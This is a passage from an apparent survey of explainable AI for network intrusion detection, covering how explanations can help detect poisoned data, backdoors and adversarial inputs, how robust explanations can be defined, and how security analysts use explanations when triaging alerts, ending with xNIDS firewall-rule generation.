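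An operator could also look for poisoned examples before the model goes into use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) describes a method that explains every training example, groups similar explanations, and shows what each group relies on. A small group of flows labeled harmless that all depend on one odd field would deserve a closer look. The computation is practical. For the 1.4 million benign flows in the cleaned version of CIC-IDS-2017, standard LIME would need 36 to 49 hours on a single process, and SHAP on XGBoost would need under three minutes. Deciding which groups are suspicious is harder, because accidental shortcuts also form groups.

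Someone with access to the finished model can plant a backdoor by changing its parameters, and the trigger might then show up in the same way. The operator might also notice that the explanations for a fixed set of test flows have changed. However, ordinary retraining also changes explanations, especially when several features carry the same information, so a change doesn't prove tampering.

### Learning what altered inputs look like

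Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, tested whether attributions can distinguish altered images from ordinary ones. They reasoned that a small alteration changes fragile details that the model relies on but leaves sturdier features, such as a car's wheels, mostly intact. The model's decision should then rest on an unusual mixture of features. In one example, the classifier labelled an altered picture of a car as a cat, and the explanation resembled those of ordinary cars in some places and ordinary cats in others.

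They built their detector in three steps:

1. Collect ordinary images, and create altered ones with a range of known attack methods, keeping those that fool the classifier.
2. For each image, use SHAP to calculate how much each neuron in the classifier's next-to-last layer contributes to each possible class.
3. Train a second neural network to tell ordinary from altered images by these contributions.

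For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the classifier had 64 neurons in that layer, so each image produced 640 numbers. The detector reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen altered image higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5.

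The detector did about as well on attacks that the researchers had left out of its training, with AUCs of 0.965 and 0.973. This is encouraging, but they left out only one combination of attack algorithm and distance measure at a time, so the training data could still contain the same algorithm with a different distance measure. They left testing against attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

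A detector with a high AUC can still raise far too many false alarms for use on a network. Fidel and colleagues report that their detector caught most types of attack at a high rate when 5% of ordinary images raised a false alarm. On a link with 10,000 new flows a second, the same rate would produce 500 false alarms a second. If one flow in 10,000 were altered and the detector caught them all, only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

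The method also needs access to the classifier's internal layers, which a vendor may not provide. Fidel and colleagues recommend continuously adding newly discovered attacks to the training examples, which requires some of the same upkeep that makes hand-written signatures lag behind new exploits.

Later work has varied the idea. *DeepSHAP Summary for Adversarial Example Detection* calculates contributions layer by layer and records which neurons matter most. Kapri, Grolman and colleagues, in *Using image conversion techniques to detect adversarial examples in machine learning models*, point out that most such detectors were designed for uniform data such as images, which leaves models of tabular data particularly exposed. They convert tables, the format of most flow records, into images so that image networks can examine them. One of their two methods uses explanations and doesn't need labelled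 attacks.

### Testing whether one region controls the decision

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, look for something more specific, a small part of an image that forces the same answer wherever it appears. A sticker that makes a classifier see a toaster in any picture is one example. Their detector, SentiNet, needs no examples of attacks:

1. Use Grad-CAM, a method that computes a heatmap from a network's gradients, to find the region that most influenced the decision.
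2. Remove the parts of that region that also support other plausible classes.
3. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean images and count how many of them the model now assigns to the suspect class.
4. Paste the same shape filled with random noise onto the clean images and record how confident the model remains.
5. Compare both results with a boundary calculated from clean images, and flag the input if it falls well outside.

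The noise test helps distinguish malicious regions from large harmless objects, which can also change the answer by covering what is underneath. A malicious region changes many answers when pasted unaltered, but has little effect once noise replaces its content.

Chou and colleagues tested all three kinds of tampering. The detection rates count only inputs that succeeded in fooling the model.

| Task | Kind of tampering | Attacks detected | False alarms |
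|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | Modified model | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Reading road signs | Poisoned training data | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Altered input (digital patch) | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Recognising a banana on video | Altered input (printed patch) | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The poor result for road signs probably came from the explanations. The model's heatmaps were coarser than the others, so the regions SentiNet cut out often included harmless parts of the sign. A majority vote over ten frames would have removed the errors on the video, but an attacker on a network may need only one flow to get through.

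Even in the modified and poisoned models, SentiNet detects inputs that contain the trigger, not the backdoor itself, so it would miss a backdoor that nobody has used yet. The delay it adds is another obstacle. Chou and colleagues estimate 2.5 seconds per image, assuming a more efficient version of one step, but the version they ran took nearly twice as long.

It isn't obvious how to apply the method to network traffic. Raw packets have regions of a sort, in blocks of neighbouring bytes, but neighbouring columns in a flow record may be unrelated. Pasting TCP flags into a UDP flow would also create traffic that can't exist. Accidental shortcuts could cause false alarms too. If a model has learned to recognise attacks by their TTL, copying that TTL into harmless flows may make the model classify them all as attacks, even though nobody tampered with the model.

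### Attacks on a network detector

El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested how explanations change when someone alters network data. They attacked a neural network on four public datasets with FGSM and PGD, two standard methods that use the model's gradients to choose the changes. They then repaired the altered flows so they followed protocol rules and checked whether the attacks still worked.

When the attacks could change each feature by up to a tenth of its range, FGSM made the network misclassify 63.7% of the flows it had previously classified correctly. Repairing the altered flows to obey the rules reduced this to 51.5%. For PGD, the repair reduced the rate from 74.6% to 58.8%. About a fifth of each attack's successes therefore disappeared. But the rules were applied only after each attack had finished its search, so an attacker who searched among valid flows from the start might succeed more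 often.

The researchers then examined whether explanations pointed to the features that the attack had changed.

| Method | Top-ranked feature was an altered one | Overlap for the top three features | Average rank of altered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SHAP | 0% | 0% | 123.0 |
| Protocol-aware SHAP | 3.8% | 12.2% | 87.5 |
| Standard LIME | 6.4% | 20.0% | 73.0 |
| Protocol-aware LIME | 15.2% | 38.4% | 41.2 |

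Protocol-aware LIME did more than twice as well as the standard version, but in about 85% of cases its top-ranked feature was still one that the attack hadn't changed. The comparison also lacks a random ranking, which would do equally well on the top feature if the attacks had changed 15% of the features. El-Mahmoud and colleagues recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, not to trigger automatic responses. That seems right, because the test started with flows known to have been attacked, so it didn't measure how often the explanations of ordinary flows would look equally suspicious.

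They also measured how much each explanation changed under FGSM followed by repair, using the cosine similarity between the attributions $a$ before the attack and $b$ after it:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the attributions keep the same proportions, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. With the smallest changes, protocol-aware Integrated Gradients scored 0.83 and standard SHAP 0.70. With the largest, they fell to 0.18 and 0.04. Standard LIME scored 0.04 even with the smallest changes, perhaps largely because its explanations can vary from run to run. Explanations changed a great deal under attack, but an operator can't use this directly as an alarm, because they see only the altered flow and have no original to compare it with.

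### What would a robust explanation have to guarantee?

Chou and colleagues reported that SentiNet withstood attackers who knew how it worked, but Noppel later showed that attackers can falsify explanations to hide tampering, even from SentiNet. A defence therefore has to protect the explanations as well as the model's decisions.

Researchers disagree about what protection means. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, found that different authors used the same phrase for different kinds of robustness. They built a set of definitions by combining two choices, which pairs of inputs to compare and how similar their explanations must be. One common definition requires that, for every altered version $\tilde x$ of an input $x$,

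$$d_X(x,\tilde x)\le\delta\ \text{ and }\ F(x)=F(\tilde x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_E\bigl(h(x),h(\tilde x)\bigr)\le\varepsilon$$

$F$ is the model's decision and $h$ is its explanation, while $d_X$ and $d_E$ measure the distance between two inputs and between two explanations. Under this definition, if two inputs are close and get the same decision, their explanations must also be close. The definition allows explanations to differ in overall scale, but this version of the formula omits that allowance.

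Another definition makes the permitted difference depend on how far apart the inputs are:

$$d_E\bigl(h(x),h(\tilde x)\bigr)\le K\,d_X(x,\tilde x)$$

This is stricter in one respect, because tiny changes to the input can cause only tiny changes to the explanation. It also implies a fixed limit for nearby inputs. With $K=2$, explanations for inputs at most 0.05 apart can differ by at most 0.10. A fixed limit doesn't imply the stricter condition, because an explanation could still jump suddenly by up to 0.10.

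An operator can't simply choose the strictest definition of stability, which requires explanations to stay similar for all nearby flows. If an attacker alters a flow slightly and the model's decision switches from "attack" to "harmless", the explanation will barely change, and a detector like Fidel and colleagues' loses the trace it depends on. The definition that compares only flows with the same decision allows the explanation to reveal the switch but doesn't require it. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that defences against different attackers may need conflicting properties. Steady explanations help an analyst compare similar alerts, but a tampering detector needs explanations that react to the alteration.

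The definitions also don't require an explanation to be informative, so a method that gives every flow the same attributions satisfies all of them. "Close" is harder to define for traffic than for images. Small changes are a reasonable assumption for images because an attacker usually wants people not to notice them, but an attacker can make large changes to a flow as long as the attack still works. Noppel and Wressnegger add that two of their mathematical results don't apply to categorical features, such as the protocol.

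Proving that a model meets one of these definitions is possible only in limited cases. Some neural networks divide the input space into many regions and compute the score as a linear function within each one. The gradient is constant inside a region, so software can calculate how far an input can move before an explanation based on plain gradients could change. Another technique averages over many noisy copies of the input and guarantees, with high probability, that a certain number of the top-ranked features will stay the same within a given distance. Noppel and Wressnegger leave open how to obtain such guarantees for explanation methods that don't use gradients, such as LIME.

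### Training models to give stable explanations

Developers can also make explanations harder to manipulate by changing how they train the model. In adversarial training, they repeatedly attack their own model and train it to give the right answer for the altered inputs. An extended version adds a penalty for explanations that change:

$$\min_\theta\;\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\bigr)+\lambda\,d_E\bigl(h_\theta(x),h_\theta(\tilde x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

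Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\ell$ measures the error on the altered input $\tilde x$ with its correct label $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A model could make the penalty zero by giving every input the same explanation, so Noppel's own versions also penalise explanations that differ from the original model's.

Noppel compared nine training methods on CIFAR-10, using Grad-CAM explanations, and found that the extra penalty was mostly not worthwhile. Three ordinary forms of adversarial training, which ignore explanations, reduced the success rate to 0% for attacks that aimed to produce a chosen explanation without changing the decision, and they changed the explanations of clean images only slightly. Most of the methods designed to protect explanations failed that test. The ordinary methods probably succeeded because they smooth the model's behaviour around each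 image, which keeps gradients from changing abruptly.

The protection for decisions was much weaker. Ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy on images altered to cause mistakes from 0% to just over 40%, so the model still misclassified more than half of them. Accuracy on clean images fell, from at least 91.57% in the original models. The explanation-aware versions regularly exceeded 80% on these images, which was better than the ordinary ones. ATEX, another method designed to protect explanations, lost almost no accuracy on clean images but stayed below 10% on altered ones.

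On two graphics cards, one pass through the training data took 91 to 96 seconds with the ordinary methods and about 600 seconds with the explanation-aware ones. Even the faster methods could be a burden for a detector that needs frequent retraining. The results may also not apply to network traffic. Grad-CAM works only on convolutional neural networks, while many flow detectors are random forests or gradient boosting machines, which have no gradients to train against in this way. A network version would also need altered flows that follow protocol rules.

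### Hardening the explanation method

Some defences change the explanation method rather than the model. One averages explanations over many noisy copies of the input, so that no single copy has much influence. With 50 copies, this takes about 50 times as long, and adding noise to network flows can produce flows that could not occur. Another defence combines several explanation methods, because attacks usually target one method and often don't work on others. But LIME and SHAP disagree about network detectors even when there is no attack, so a combined ranking may be stable but not easy to interpret.

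A third option removes the parts of an explanation that describe changes never seen in real data. Noppel and Wressnegger consider it effective against modified models as well, because the correction depends only on the data. It requires trustworthy data and a good description of how real inputs vary.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues' rules for valid flows allow a more direct check. The software records every flow the explanation method submits and every answer the model returns, then tests the flows against the rules. If all the flows are valid, the researchers' theorem guarantees that the model's behaviour on impossible flows hasn't distorted the explanation.

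If LIME submits 5,000 copies of a flow with 78 features, recording the queries takes about 3 MB per explanation, or 9 GB a day for 3,000 alerts. Processing time is a bigger burden. Protocol-aware LIME took 14 to 18 times as long as the standard version, although part of this may come from its different sampling. The check covers only the rules that somebody has written, and a trigger made of valid traffic would pass. El-Mahmoud and colleagues haven't tested their method against attackers who target the explanations.

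### Which attackers would be caught?

The image experiments suggest that an explanation-based detector can catch attackers who reuse known methods or depend on one compact trigger, if they don't try to evade it. It is much less likely to catch attackers who know about it and adapt, or who spread small changes over many features. For network traffic, El-Mahmoud and colleagues' results don't yet support relying on explanations to catch either kind of attacker.

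Digital signatures work better than explanations against someone who modifies a model after its release. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the model file, and signs it with a private key. The operator's software computes the hash again before loading the model, and the check fails if even one of the model's internal numbers has changed. This takes seconds, needs no examples of attacks, and almost never rejects an intact file. Unlike SentiNet, it can also detect a backdoor that was added after signing but hasn't been used yet.

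A signature proves only that the file is the one the publisher signed. If the publisher trained the model on poisoned data, the signature will still be valid. A signature also gives an outside auditor little assurance when the company under audit holds the key and supplies its own explanations.

Data provenance is a record of where each batch of training data came from and who labelled it. If a source turns out to have supplied poisoned data, the operator can use this record to remove that source's data and retrain the model. But an attacker can also send misleading traffic past the operator's own sensors, and the record won't reveal the poisoning because the data did come from a trusted source. Grouping the explanations of training examples could help in this case because it shows what the model learned from the data, regardless of where the data came from.

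Signatures and provenance cannot stop altered traffic, because the attacker changes neither the model nor its training data. Explanations would be most valuable here, but the operator would have to explain nearly every flow and tolerate the false alarms. A conventional detection rule that inspects the content of requests may be a better second check, because it can still match a known exploit after an attacker has changed its timing or packet sizes. It does not help if the exploit is new or if encryption hides the content.

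## Do explanations help security analysts judge alerts?

Analysts usually have other evidence besides an alert's explanation, such as system logs, packets and records of what each machine is for. The explanation may still satisfy analysts, help them decide faster, or make their decisions more accurate. These benefits don't always occur together. For example, a convincing explanation of a false alarm could satisfy an analyst and speed up the decision, but lead them to treat the alert as a real attack.

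Studying what analysts like is easier than testing whether explanations improve their decisions, which requires alerts with known causes and hours of analysts' time. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, reviewed 55 papers with user studies, found by searching for work on SOCs, false alarms and explanations. Of these, 34 relied on interviews and nine on questionnaires, while only seven had participants carry out a practical exercise.

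### What analysts say they want

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners, including front-line analysts, team leads, developers and managers. The researchers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help. Sixteen participants liked the idea of seeing similar past examples, and 16 liked seeing the relevant history of the file or address in question. Fifteen liked highlighted features, the kind of explanation that LIME and SHAP produce, and 14 liked a confidence score. Two thought none of the four would meet their needs.

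Only three of the 18 people had seen highlighted features in a security tool, and seven had seen confidence scores, so their approval mostly reflects what they expected from tools they hadn't used.

Ten participants wanted explanations to help them check whether the model was right, and nine wanted help understanding the attack. Highlighted features could serve both purposes, but nobody mentioned using confidence scores to understand an attack. Several asked for information that feature attributions don't contain, such as who might be behind the attack and which addresses to block. One manager didn't know anyone who reacts to an alert without investigating it first. If that is typical, an explanation saves time only when it shortens the investigation.

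Some participants worried that a wrong explanation might lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive.

A larger study, *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), had similar findings. The researchers collected 248 survey responses from SOC staff and interviewed 24 analysts. They recruited partly by asking participants to pass on the invitation, which may have favoured well-connected people. The interviewees generally preferred a short summary and clear next steps to details of the model. They also wanted context. A SOC manager said a percentage would mean more with some information about how the model arrived at it. Junior analysts needed quick indications of what to do, while senior threat hunters wanted access to the model's internals.

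Rastogi and colleagues used the interviews to draw a curve on which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. They coded what analysts said about trust and detail, then averaged the scores. The curve describes attitudes and can't show how much explanation leads to the best decisions.

Rastogi and colleagues also report results from a simulated SOC in which analysts handled ten alerts. The analysts took an average of 3.3 minutes per alert with explanations adapted to their role, compared with 4.1 minutes with basic ones. But the researchers don't state how many analysts took part or how often the analysts were right, so the time saved may have come from better information or from less checking.

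### Accepting an output is not judging it

According to Rastogi and colleagues, analysts were consistently willing to accept explained outputs even when the model was less accurate, as long as the explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence. The interview evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from one analyst, who said that extra information with 60% accuracy could still save time in about 60% of cases, and that experience would show when not to trust it. The study did not measure whether analysts could tell when not to trust the information.

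If the finding is right, it is a warning about over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when one should have rejected it. Suppose each alert needs a yes-or-no decision, and the analyst either accepts the model's answer or chooses the opposite one. The analyst's accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-b)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the model's answers that are right, $a$ is the share of right answers that the analyst accepts, and $b$ is the share of wrong answers that the analyst accepts. An analyst who ignores the model and is right 83% of the time has $a=0.83$ and $b=0.17$, so their accuracy is 83% whatever the value of $p$. If explanations then persuade this analyst to accept every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time, $a$ and $b$ both become 1, and the analyst's accuracy falls to 60%.

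A useful explanation would raise $a$, lower $b$ or do both. An explanation that only makes every output more convincing would raise both. If the model is right 95% of the time, accepting every output would raise the analyst's accuracy from 83% to 95%, so over-reliance doesn't always lower accuracy. But the analyst would no longer catch any of the model's errors, and the human approval that 70% of the organisations in Darktrace's survey require would become a formality.

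Satisfaction surveys can't detect this because they don't separate $a$ from $b$. Researchers have to include alerts that the model gets wrong and count how often people accept the model's judgment on them.

### A tool that analysts rarely opened

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) added explanations to the software of a working security team and recorded what the team's 11 analysts did. A classifier labeled files such as PDFs, and the new tool used SHAP to list the ten features that most influenced each label. Like analysts who monitor network traffic, the team had to decide whether an automated alert deserved further action, though its alerts were about files.

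The researchers logged activity for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them to events for deeper investigation. They opened an older explanation tool for two of the nine events before the change, and the new one for two of the eight events after it. Only one of the 11 analysts answered the questionnaire about trust and satisfaction.

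Nyre-Yu and colleagues judged the deployment a failure for incident handling. They also state that the tool didn't improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but their data can't establish whether it did, because the published records show only whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether they were right. The tool's effect on speed is equally uncertain. Events for which someone opened an explanation stayed open for an average of 85 minutes before the change and 724 minutes after it, but each average covers only two events, and one of the later two stayed open for almost a day.

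The tool's location was part of the problem, because analysts had to leave their main screen and unfold a menu in another program. Some had also missed the training session. But the researchers concluded that their basic assumption had been wrong too. The analysts had to decide about the file, which they could examine directly, and working out why one of several detection systems had reached its verdict often took them away from that task.

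The analysts may also have trusted the classifier already. The classifier gave a definite answer in 16 of the 17 events, and analysts agreed with it in 15. Their agreement could mean that the classifier was accurate or that they deferred to it. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, participants from outside security operations often agreed with a model whatever its explanation contained.

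The people who maintained the model were more interested. The three whom the researchers interviewed, whose work includes finding wrong predictions and choosing new training examples, also wanted the tool to show the model's confidence. Designers were also the ones who used explanations to find shortcuts in network detectors, as Jacobs and colleagues did with Trustee. Explanations plausibly help designers more than analysts because designers have to understand the model, whereas analysts' work is to understand the alert.

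### A controlled experiment with novices

Experiments can show more about accuracy because the researchers know the right answers. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that chooses which information to show for each alert. The assistant learned what to show from simulated analysts, programs that requested groups of features, such as packet counts or payload details, and then classified the traffic.

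Twelve of the 13 participants had never used an intrusion detection system. Each participant classified four alerts under each of three conditions. The baseline showed all the features, the "one-time" condition showed only the features ContextBuddy had selected, and the "iterative" condition let participants switch between that selection and the full set.

| | All features | ContextBuddy's selection | Free to switch |
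|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average time per alert | 187 s | 142 s | 183 s |
| Confidence in own decisions (0–100%) | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

ContextBuddy's selection raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. The effect size was $r=0.83$, calculated from the test statistic $Z$ and the number of participants $N$:

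$$r=\frac{Z}{\sqrt{N}}=\frac{2.994}{\sqrt{13}}\approx 0.83$$

Researchers usually call any effect above 0.5 large. People trusted the explanations slightly less in the condition where they performed best, so measuring only trust would have missed the improvement.

However, the experiment didn't include a condition without explanations. Its three conditions differed in how much information participants had to deal with, and participants reported using SHAP-based explanations about equally in all of them, at 4.1 to 4.2 on a scale up to 5. The result fits the interviewees' complaints about too much detail, but it doesn't show that SHAP improved participants' decisions.

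The gain also depends heavily on a few alerts. The 13 participants made 52 decisions in each condition, and the number of correct ones rose from 34 in the baseline to 45 with explanations. Seven of the 11 extra correct decisions were on false positives, which every participant had misjudged in the baseline. Each participant saw only one false positive per condition. The researchers chose similar alerts for each condition, but a small difference in difficulty could still have affected the result.

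Over-reliance doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because people using ContextBuddy's selection classified more alerts correctly than ContextBuddy did on its own (75%). Singh and colleagues showed evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer, to keep participants from simply accepting one. They didn't test a version with recommendations, so it is unclear how much this precaution helped. In earlier simulations, the software analysts adopted ContextBuddy's suggestions whenever these raised their confidence, which turned about 15 correct decisions into wrong ones.

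Accuracy fell back to baseline when participants could switch between the two views. Fatigue may have contributed, since this condition always came last. Some participants also said the two views sometimes suggested different answers, and as novices they had little basis for choosing between them.

Even the faster condition took over two minutes per alert. At that speed, reviewing 3,000 alerts a day would take 118 hours, which is about 15 eight-hour shifts. Experienced analysts are probably faster, but saving a little time on each alert won't make it possible to investigate them all.

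### How well do analysts explain their own decisions?

Until recently, there was little evidence on how well analysts explain their decisions, although critics often fault models for being unable to explain theirs. Moosmann and colleagues tested 12 full-time analysts in one European SOC in April 2025. The analysts had 30 minutes for six cases based on real alarms from their own network, and they used their normal tools without AI assistance. For each case, they had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and explain why in their own words.

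| What had caused the alarm | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by the company's own vulnerability scanner | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic, allowed by a special firewall rule | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with a server that controls malware | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | 9 | 2 |
| A machine on an unstable WiFi network resending packets | 9 | 3 |
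| Malicious script, which security software had quarantined | 10 | 4 |

The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right (83%). Four of the six alarms were false, so an analyst who dismissed every alarm would have scored 67%. The analysts wrote explanations for 57 of their correct decisions, and 22 of these explanations (39%) gave the real cause, although the counts for the individual cases add up to 23. Those 22 explanations cover 31% of all 72 decisions.

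Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations. One of the weakest explanations came from a participant with more than ten years in IT. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or in the asset database, which records each machine's purpose. The best performers compared several log fields and checked them against that database.

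These figures may understate what the analysts knew. They had about five minutes per case, and some may have understood the cause but described it badly. The coders also had to judge free-text answers, and initially agreed on 82% of them. Moosmann and colleagues don't claim that the results apply to other SOCs. They mention an earlier study in which four analysts each judged the same ten alerts and got 36 of 40 right, which suggests that high accuracy isn't unusual for professionals.

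The 83% is the baseline that explanation tools have to beat. ContextBuddy's participants started at 65%, so they had far more room to improve. Analysts who are already right 83% of the time can't gain 21 points, and a study would need many more decisions to detect a smaller gain.

### What standard does this set for machines?

A machine's explanations should not be considered good enough if they are right 39% of the time, because analysts see them before deciding and a wrong one can cause a wrong decision. Analysts gave their own explanations after they had decided, and a bad explanation often accompanied a good decision.

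The two kinds of explanation also differ in what they explain. Moosmann and colleagues asked why the alarm was true or false, which depends on facts about the network, while LIME and SHAP explain why the model gave a particular score. In the first case in the table, the traffic really was a port scan, and a detector might have recognised it by the right features. Even if SHAP reported those features with perfect faithfulness, the analyst would still need to know that the source was the company's own scanner. That fact came from the asset database and doesn't appear in a flow record.

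The coders' rules suggest a more demanding standard. The coders generally accepted an explanation if it showed an understanding of the cause or would be useful to another analyst. They rejected answers that only repeated the alarm's name, such as "Suspected Botnet", or stated that security software had found the file malicious. SnortML's standard message, which reports a potential threat found by a neural network, would also fail by that rule. The coders might accept a list of attributions for the malicious script if it identified something unusual about the file. They would probably reject one for the developers' traffic, where the cause was a local firewall rule and even the analysts gave only one correct explanation.

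A tool could help most by supplying the facts that analysts had trouble finding. Moosmann and colleagues recommend adding information about machines and known business processes to alerts. Much of this is ordinary database work, and the added information would help with alerts from hand-written signatures as well as learned models.

### Matching explanations to what analysts know

El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared explanations with the features that experts expect. This method takes far less of analysts' time than an experiment, because they have to name the features only once.

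*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI explanations at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. The study's neural network sorts groups of Suricata alerts into "important" and "irrelevant", and it classified 3,985 of 4,000 test examples correctly. The university's SOC analysts named five features they use to make the same distinction, including how often a signature fires per day and how closely a group of alerts resembles earlier ones.

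The researchers then explained 2,000 of the network's decisions with four methods and measured the overlap:

$$\text{relevance rank accuracy}=\frac{|\text{top features}\cap\text{analysts' features}|}{|\text{analysts' features}|}$$

The table shows this overlap alongside two tests of faithfulness. One measures the correlation between attributions and changes in the score when features are replaced, and the other measures how consistently larger attributions go with larger changes.

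| Method | Overlap with analysts' features | Faithfulness correlation | Consistency (monotonicity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.68 | 0.76 | 78% |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.42 | 60% |
| SHAP | 0.47 | 0.40 | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 74% |

DeepLIFT included about 3.4 of the analysts' five features on average, and Integrated Gradients only 1.7. All four methods explained the same network, so the differences come from the methods, not from what the network had learned. Kalakoti and colleagues consider the overlap strong and see it as validating the explanations. But an analyst using Integrated Gradients would typically find most of the expected features missing, and might wrongly conclude that the network had learned something odd.

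DeepLIFT again scored highest on the share of total attribution that went to the analysts' features, with an average of 0.78, but the standard deviation was 25.3. Positive and negative attributions can nearly cancel out, and dividing by a total close to zero produces very large values. The average is therefore a very poor measure of the share in a typical explanation.

Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, take the expected features from public catalogues instead of from one team. MITRE ATT&CK describes attackers' techniques, and D3FEND describes defences against them. The researchers use these to compile a set of features $F_c$ for each type of attack $c$, and compare it with the explanation's top $k$ features $E_x(k)$ for a flow $x$:

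$$\text{precision}=\frac{|E_x(k)\cap F_c|}{|E_x(k)|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|E_x(k)\cap F_c|}{|F_c|}$$

If the catalogues point to six features and three of them appear in an explanation's top five, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.5. Precision is the share of the explanation that an expert would recognise, and recall is the share of the expected features that it includes. Measuring them separately is useful because a longer list can raise recall while making the important features harder to find among irrelevant ones.

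For each type of attack, Alquliti and colleagues average these scores over only the flows that the model classified correctly. The averages therefore exclude the flows it misclassified, where an analyst most needs a warning.

### Why agreement with experts doesn't show faithfulness

The overlap score compares an explanation with the TalTech analysts' five features and doesn't take the neural network into account. A program that ignored the network and printed those five features for every alert would score a perfect 1.0, even though its output would contain no information about the network.

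A detector may rely on repeated login attempts, as an expert would hope, or on TTL, the shortcut that Trustee found in several models. An explanation may name either one.

| The model relied on | The explanation names | Agrees with experts | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login attempts | Login attempts | Yes | Yes |
| TTL | TTL | No | Yes |
| TTL | Login attempts | Yes | No |
| Login attempts | TTL | No | No |

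The analyst sees only the features that the explanation lists. If it lists login attempts, the analyst can't tell whether the model is sound or whether it is defective and the explanation is misleading. If developers choose explanation methods by how well they agree with experts, they may favour methods that hide a model's shortcuts. This would make over-reliance worse, because explanations that match analysts' existing beliefs are also likely to persuade them.

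In the TalTech results, the methods happened to rank in the same order by overlap as by faithfulness correlation. The other faithfulness test ranked them differently, with Integrated Gradients second and LIME last. Results from four methods on one network can't show that agreement is a reliable substitute for faithfulness.

Agreement with analysts still matters because an explanation can be faithful to the detector but useless to an analyst who doesn't recognise anything in it. EXP-SEC, a framework by Kumar and Thing, is meant to separate the task of explaining the detector faithfully from that of making the explanation recognisable to analysts. One module picks out the packets or flow that probably caused the alert. Another computes which features and groups of features influenced the detector, allowing groups to overlap and some to matter more than others. A further module translates the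 result into terms that analysts use.

Kumar and Thing report that EXP-SEC beat xNIDS on measures that account for groups and overlaps, and did about as well on conventional ones. Those measures test the computed attributions, not their translation. The translation can introduce errors, for example by naming a familiar attack when the detector relied on a shortcut. To test whether the translated explanations mislead analysts, researchers could give them a mix of correct and incorrect alerts, some with the explanation and some without, and compare how many incorrect alerts they accept in each case.

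## Can explanations justify actions a network takes by itself?

When a network blocks a connection by itself, the block takes effect before anyone reads the explanation. If it wrongly blocks a bakery's payment traffic, customers can't pay by card while the explanation waits in a queue. An alert would leave the connection open and give an analyst time to find the mistake. The rest of the connection might also show that it was an ordinary payment, but blocking it prevents the analyst from seeing that evidence.

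Software can use an explanation to choose an action, for example by blocking only the packets that made a flow suspicious. People can also use one afterwards to judge whether the action was right, but this requires much more information.

### How xNIDS writes a firewall rule

Wei and colleagues designed xNIDS to choose actions. Once it has worked out which features and earlier packets led to an alert, it writes a rule in four steps:

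1. Among the packets that contributed to the alert, find the largest number that share a source address, a port or a protocol.
2. Set the rule's scope. If the port or protocol count is the largest, several machines are probably involved, and the rule covers all of them. Otherwise the traffic probably comes from one machine. The rule then covers that machine if the important features include several protocols or ports, and only the flow if they don't.
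3. Adjust the scope to the operator's block strategy. "Passive" narrows rules for whole machines to single flows, "assertive" leaves the scope alone, and "aggressive" widens rules for flows to whole machines.
4. Fill in what to match, what to do with it, the rule's priority and its time limit, then translate the result for a particular firewall.

Operators can also whitelist critical services, which exempts them from every other rule.

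In one xNIDS example, the largest counts are 12 packets from one address and nine with the same protocol. The important features are TCP, the SYN flag and the address, so xNIDS chooses a rule for a single flow. But the operator has selected the aggressive strategy, so the final rule drops all traffic from that address for ten minutes, even though the explanation pointed only to connection requests.

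### What the rules blocked

Wei and colleagues tested the rules on recorded traffic from five kinds of attack, including denial of service, botnets and network scans. They then looked for the causes of wrong blocks, made corrections and measured again.

| Strategy | Malicious traffic blocked | Legitimate traffic blocked | Legitimate traffic blocked after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 74.28% | 0.32% | under 0.04% |
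| Assertive | 95.72% | 1.46% | under 0.04% |
| Aggressive | 97.34% | no average given | up to 0.2% |

Before the corrections, even the assertive strategy could have blocked a lot of legitimate traffic on an ordinary network, where most packets are harmless. Suppose 1% of a million packets are malicious and the same averages apply. The passive strategy would stop about 7,400 malicious packets and 3,200 legitimate ones, while the assertive strategy would stop about 9,600 malicious packets and 14,500 legitimate ones.

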